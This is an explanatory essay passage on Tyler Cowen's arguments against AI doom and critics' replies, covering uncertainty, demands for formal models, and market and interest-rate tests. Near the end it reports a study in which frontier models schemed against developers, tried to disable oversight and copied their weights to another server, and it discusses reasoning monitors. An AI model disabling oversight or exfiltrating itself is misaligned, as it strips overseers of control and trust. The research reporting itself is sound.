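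Cowen told Hellermark that he would raise his growth estimate immediately if he saw highly inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to adopt AI, though he thought this very unlikely. When Hellermark asked whether AI systems could solve their own bottlenecks instead, Cowen said some sectors would run without people, but not most of the economy in the next 20 or 30 years.

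## Why does Cowen doubt that AI will destroy humanity, and what do critics reply?

Cowen doubts that AI will destroy humanity because he thinks nobody can foresee what such an important technology will do. He also complains that people who predict a catastrophe have no formal model of it and don't invest as if they believed it. Critics reply that deep uncertainty is a reason to worry, and that people who bet on the end of the world would gain little by winning. Cowen's arguments, like his views on AI and growth, come from his writing and from talks and interviews with other hosts, not from his conversations with Walker.

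Cowen was already sceptical in December 2022, when ChatGPT was weeks old. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) quotes a talk he gave that month at the University of St Andrews, in which he described the fear that AI "may pulp us into paperclips". The image comes from a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything else, including people. He wondered how this fear had become intertwined with campaigns against malaria in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In an interview with Jon Baskin for the magazine *The Point*, he said he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world".

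### The argument from unpredictability

Cowen set out his main argument in a March 2023 blog post, which The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He wrote that nobody had any real idea what the printing press would bring when printing began. It enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but he also connected it with the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Even so, he thinks anyone replaying history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat".

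Cowen concludes that people should take a view of "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific long-run outcome, including extinction, as unlikely. He thinks others end up more frightened because destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to picture how a society holds together. Someone who reasons about the future from scratch therefore grows gloomier the longer they continue. He still supports work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures.

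The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, so he too thinks survival is more likely, but he objects to this reasoning. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he argues, the situation would be radically uncertain, but nobody would find the uncertainty reassuring.

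Alexander looked for a stronger version of the argument and suggested Cowen might mean that no major invention since the start of farming has killed everyone, so the next one probably won't either. He countered that, by his rough count, a more intelligent species has replaced its human or near-human predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor died out every time. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, so Cowen needs a reason to prefer the first.

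Cowen might also mean that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures. But counting futures gives a probability only if they are equally likely. The aliens could be coming to trade, study people or preach, and thinking of additional friendly motives doesn't make their ship any safer. A lack of proof doesn't make the probability of extinction zero either. Alexander recalled that early in the pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence of the coronavirus spreading between people, before anyone had studied the question.

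Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a similar weakness. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That person would give extinction 50% if the options are extinction and survival, but a third if survival is split into survival in misery and survival in comfort. But Alexander doesn't get his 33% from this rule. He says it comes from thinking about AI for a long time, and he wants Cowen to do the same and name a number. Cowen had called the danger a "distant possibility", which could mean 1% or 10%.

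Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered Cowen's post almost line by line. He agreed with Cowen about nearly every earlier technology and about GPT-4, whose direct risks he thought acceptable. His main objection was that many different scenarios lead to catastrophe. If people build something that is faster and more intelligent than they are, can copy itself and pursues goals, he expects it to take control of the future by default, because control helps with almost any goal. He argued that being agnostic about the details therefore makes a good outcome unlikely, since only a small share of possible futures contain what people value.

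Cowen treats extinction as one specific scenario, while Mowshowitz thinks most scenarios involving very powerful AI end in extinction. Mowshowitz's point about the share of possible futures is the weaker part of his case, because companies train AI on human writing and select for behaviour that people want, rather than picking at random from all possible minds. His point about control is stronger because it depends only on an AI having ambitious goals and the ability to pursue them.

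### Whether anyone could hold back

Cowen expected readers to ask whether they would board a plane if they were radically uncertain about how it would land. He replied that staying on the ground isn't an option. He thought the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending, so people would face radical uncertainty with or without AI. AI would at least bring benefits, including help against other existential risks and perhaps a longer period of American leadership. He saw no case for waiting until China led the field, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement when governments couldn't revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

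Mowshowitz answered that someone who has to fly eventually should first work on a safer plane. He also used invented numbers to argue that rivalry with China may be a reason to accept the risk but isn't evidence that the risk is small. If an American AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone and a Chinese one had a 75% chance, the United States might be right to go first, but the chance of extinction would still be 50%. He added that treating the race as inevitable would make it faster and less safe.

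Cowen also worries about what governments would do in the name of safety. In May 2023 he appeared on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk. The episode description, which he reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), summarises his view that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain. He had similarly told Wiblin in 2018 that stopping technological progress would take totalitarian rule.

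In a Free Press essay in the summer of 2026, Cowen still held that "not much" could stop AI or slow it significantly. He allowed that some major AI companies might go bankrupt, but noted that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash.

In July 2026 Cowen joined a call to prepare for large economic changes. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) names Cowen among the statement's signatories, who by then numbered almost 2,000. The statement is about the economy, so it doesn't commit him to the AI doom argument or contradict his estimate of half a percentage point of extra growth. But by signing it he accepted that people should prepare now for an outcome nobody can predict, which is much of what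 his critics want him to accept about the risk of extinction.

### The demand for a model

Cowen has asked people who predict a catastrophe to publish a paper in a leading, refereed science journal, with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. *Where's the foom?* quotes this request ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden self-improvement). In April 2023 he responded similarly to a paper arguing that natural selection favours AIs over humans. He titled his post "Model this!" and, according to *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), wrote that he didn't understand why the author saw so much force in the argument.

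Cowen explained the demand on EconTalk, as quoted in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*. He argued that people who fear climate change or COVID can point to many models, which others can accept or reject and test against data. For AI and existential risk, he said, "there isn't a single model done", despite some 20 years of serious discussion.

Readers offered him three papers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* mainly describe technical problems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, comes closest to a model. Carlsmith used his own judgment to assign probabilities to six steps towards catastrophe, including people having strong incentives to build the dangerous kind of AI and that AI then seeking power. He multiplied the six probabilities and got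 about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

A commenter on Cowen's challenge objected that this risk doesn't seem to suit a chain of steps that must all happen. The objection matters if catastrophe could happen in several ways. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

Another commenter built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then falls rapidly once AI becomes better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing it. The commenter sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence". That seems right, because the results of such a simulation mostly follow from its assumptions.

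Other critics think Cowen is asking for the impossible. Ten million years ago, no trend in the data would have shown that the descendants of some African apes would threaten giant ground sloths on another continent. The danger came from weapons and other inventions that didn't exist yet. Another commenter, who doubts the value of AI risk research in general, called any mathematical model at this stage a "pretense of knowledge". The phrase comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Cowen had invoked against people who reason their way into fear of AI.

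Cowen's demand for a model is in tension with his agnosticism about AI's long-run effects. If nobody can foresee those effects, a model of them would deserve little trust, and the lack of one shows little about the danger. He can reasonably ask anyone who states a probability of 33% to justify it, but this challenge weakens the case for a high probability without supporting a low one.

He has a better case for peer review. In 2025 a critic found errors in the model behind *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which AI takes over AI research and may escape human control. Cowen publicised the critique and said the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal, where reviewers could have raised such problems before publication. But journal editors don't always send such work to reviewers. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, combines growth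 theory with scenarios of extinction. Growiec reported that conference audiences received it well, but that editors rejected it seven times without review.

Researchers have begun to test parts of the AI doom argument. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave six leading models a goal in simulated settings where scheming against their developers would help them reach it (*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, December 2024). Five of the six schemed in at least one test. Some tried to switch off their oversight, or to copy what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) to another server.

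These results bear on whether people could keep control of a more capable AI. They don't show that a model would scheme in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to make scheming useful and often told the models to pursue their goal at all costs. But they are the kind of data Cowen asked for, and they give some support to his critics' worries. One safeguard is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this, but warns that changes in how companies train models could make the written reasoning less reliable.

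### The market test

Cowen also thinks people who expect a catastrophe should bet on it. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he told them to buy put options on the stock market. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it gains value when the market falls. Owning AI shares doesn't impress him, because shares can earn normal returns even if their owner is completely wrong about AI. "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul," he wrote. Some people reply that markets are bad at pricing unusual long-term risks, but he answers that this is all the more reason to buy the puts.

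An investor who buys puts because they expect AI to cause extinction may not live to collect the money. Suppose a put costs $1 and pays $20 if the market crashes in the next ten years, and the investor believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in that time. Leaving ordinary crashes aside, the put would be worth $2 on average if a crash always came well before extinction. If extinction came without warning in four cases out of five, the put would pay out in only 2% of futures and would be worth 40 cents. Cowen says buying the put is hedging, not gambling, given what the buyer believes. But a hedge provides money when its owner needs it, and the put's owner would have no use for money after extinction.

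The journalist Matthew Yglesias raised a different objection in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). He reported that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip designer Nvidia. Some recommend options that pay if the whole market rises sharply. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that this might kill everyone, but the first belief matters more for share prices. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction still sees a 90% chance that people survive, perhaps with very profitable AI companies.

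Yglesias's point explains why someone sincerely worried about AI might not own put options. It also partly supports Cowen's argument, since an optimist would make the same investments. These investments are also risky. Cowen noted that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026.

Interest rates offer a better test, because a person can profit before the catastrophe. Someone who expects the world to end can borrow money, spend it now and never repay it. A standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is:

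r = ρ + p + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly probability of extinction and g is the growth rate of consumption. The weight γ reflects how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, γ equal to 1 and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. A yearly extinction risk of 1% raises it to 4%, because people save less when they may not live to spend the money, and borrowers have to offer more interest. At that risk, the chance of extinction within 30 years is about 26%. If Alexander's 33% were spread evenly over 30 years, the yearly risk would be about 1.3% and the interest rate 4.3%.

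Faster growth raises the rate too, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Cowen's extra half a percentage point of growth would raise it from 3% to 3.5%, while explosive growth of 30% a year would raise it to 31%.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), whose title refers to the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect available information. They argued that long-term real interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years, whether it turned out well or badly. Low rates are therefore evidence against both explosive growth and extinction, and high rates wouldn't show which one investors expected.

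The test measures what investors believe, and they may be wrong. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, and investors have no past extinctions to learn from. A minority who expected a catastrophe might be unable to move interest rates, because lenders limit borrowing and the borrowers would have to repay if the world survived. Government debt and ageing populations also affect rates, which makes the effect of a small extinction risk hard to detect.

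### Cowen's pessimism about the long run

Cowen is sceptical of AI doom but gloomy about the distant future. He has told Patel, and Wiblin on Conversations with Tyler, that he expects weapons or a collapse to end advanced civilisation eventually. This is compatible with thinking that AI probably won't destroy humanity soon. At a risk of 0.2% a year, civilisation would probably end within 1,000 years but would still have a 94% chance of lasting another 30.

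His pessimism is harder to reconcile with his reasons for dismissing the AI doom argument. The prediction that weapons will eventually end civilisation is also about the long-run effects of technology. It requires only a small danger that lasts long enough, not any specific war, just as Mowshowitz's argument doesn't require any specific story about AI. AI could also make weapons easier to develop, which would increase the danger Cowen takes seriously even if no AI ever escaped human control. He thinks AI could also reduce other existential risks, but because he is agnostic, he can't say which effect will be larger.

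The market test couldn't confirm Cowen's pessimism about weapons either. A yearly risk of 0.2% would raise the interest rate in the example from 3% to 3.2%, so investors could share his fear, or fear AI just as much, without clearly affecting prices.
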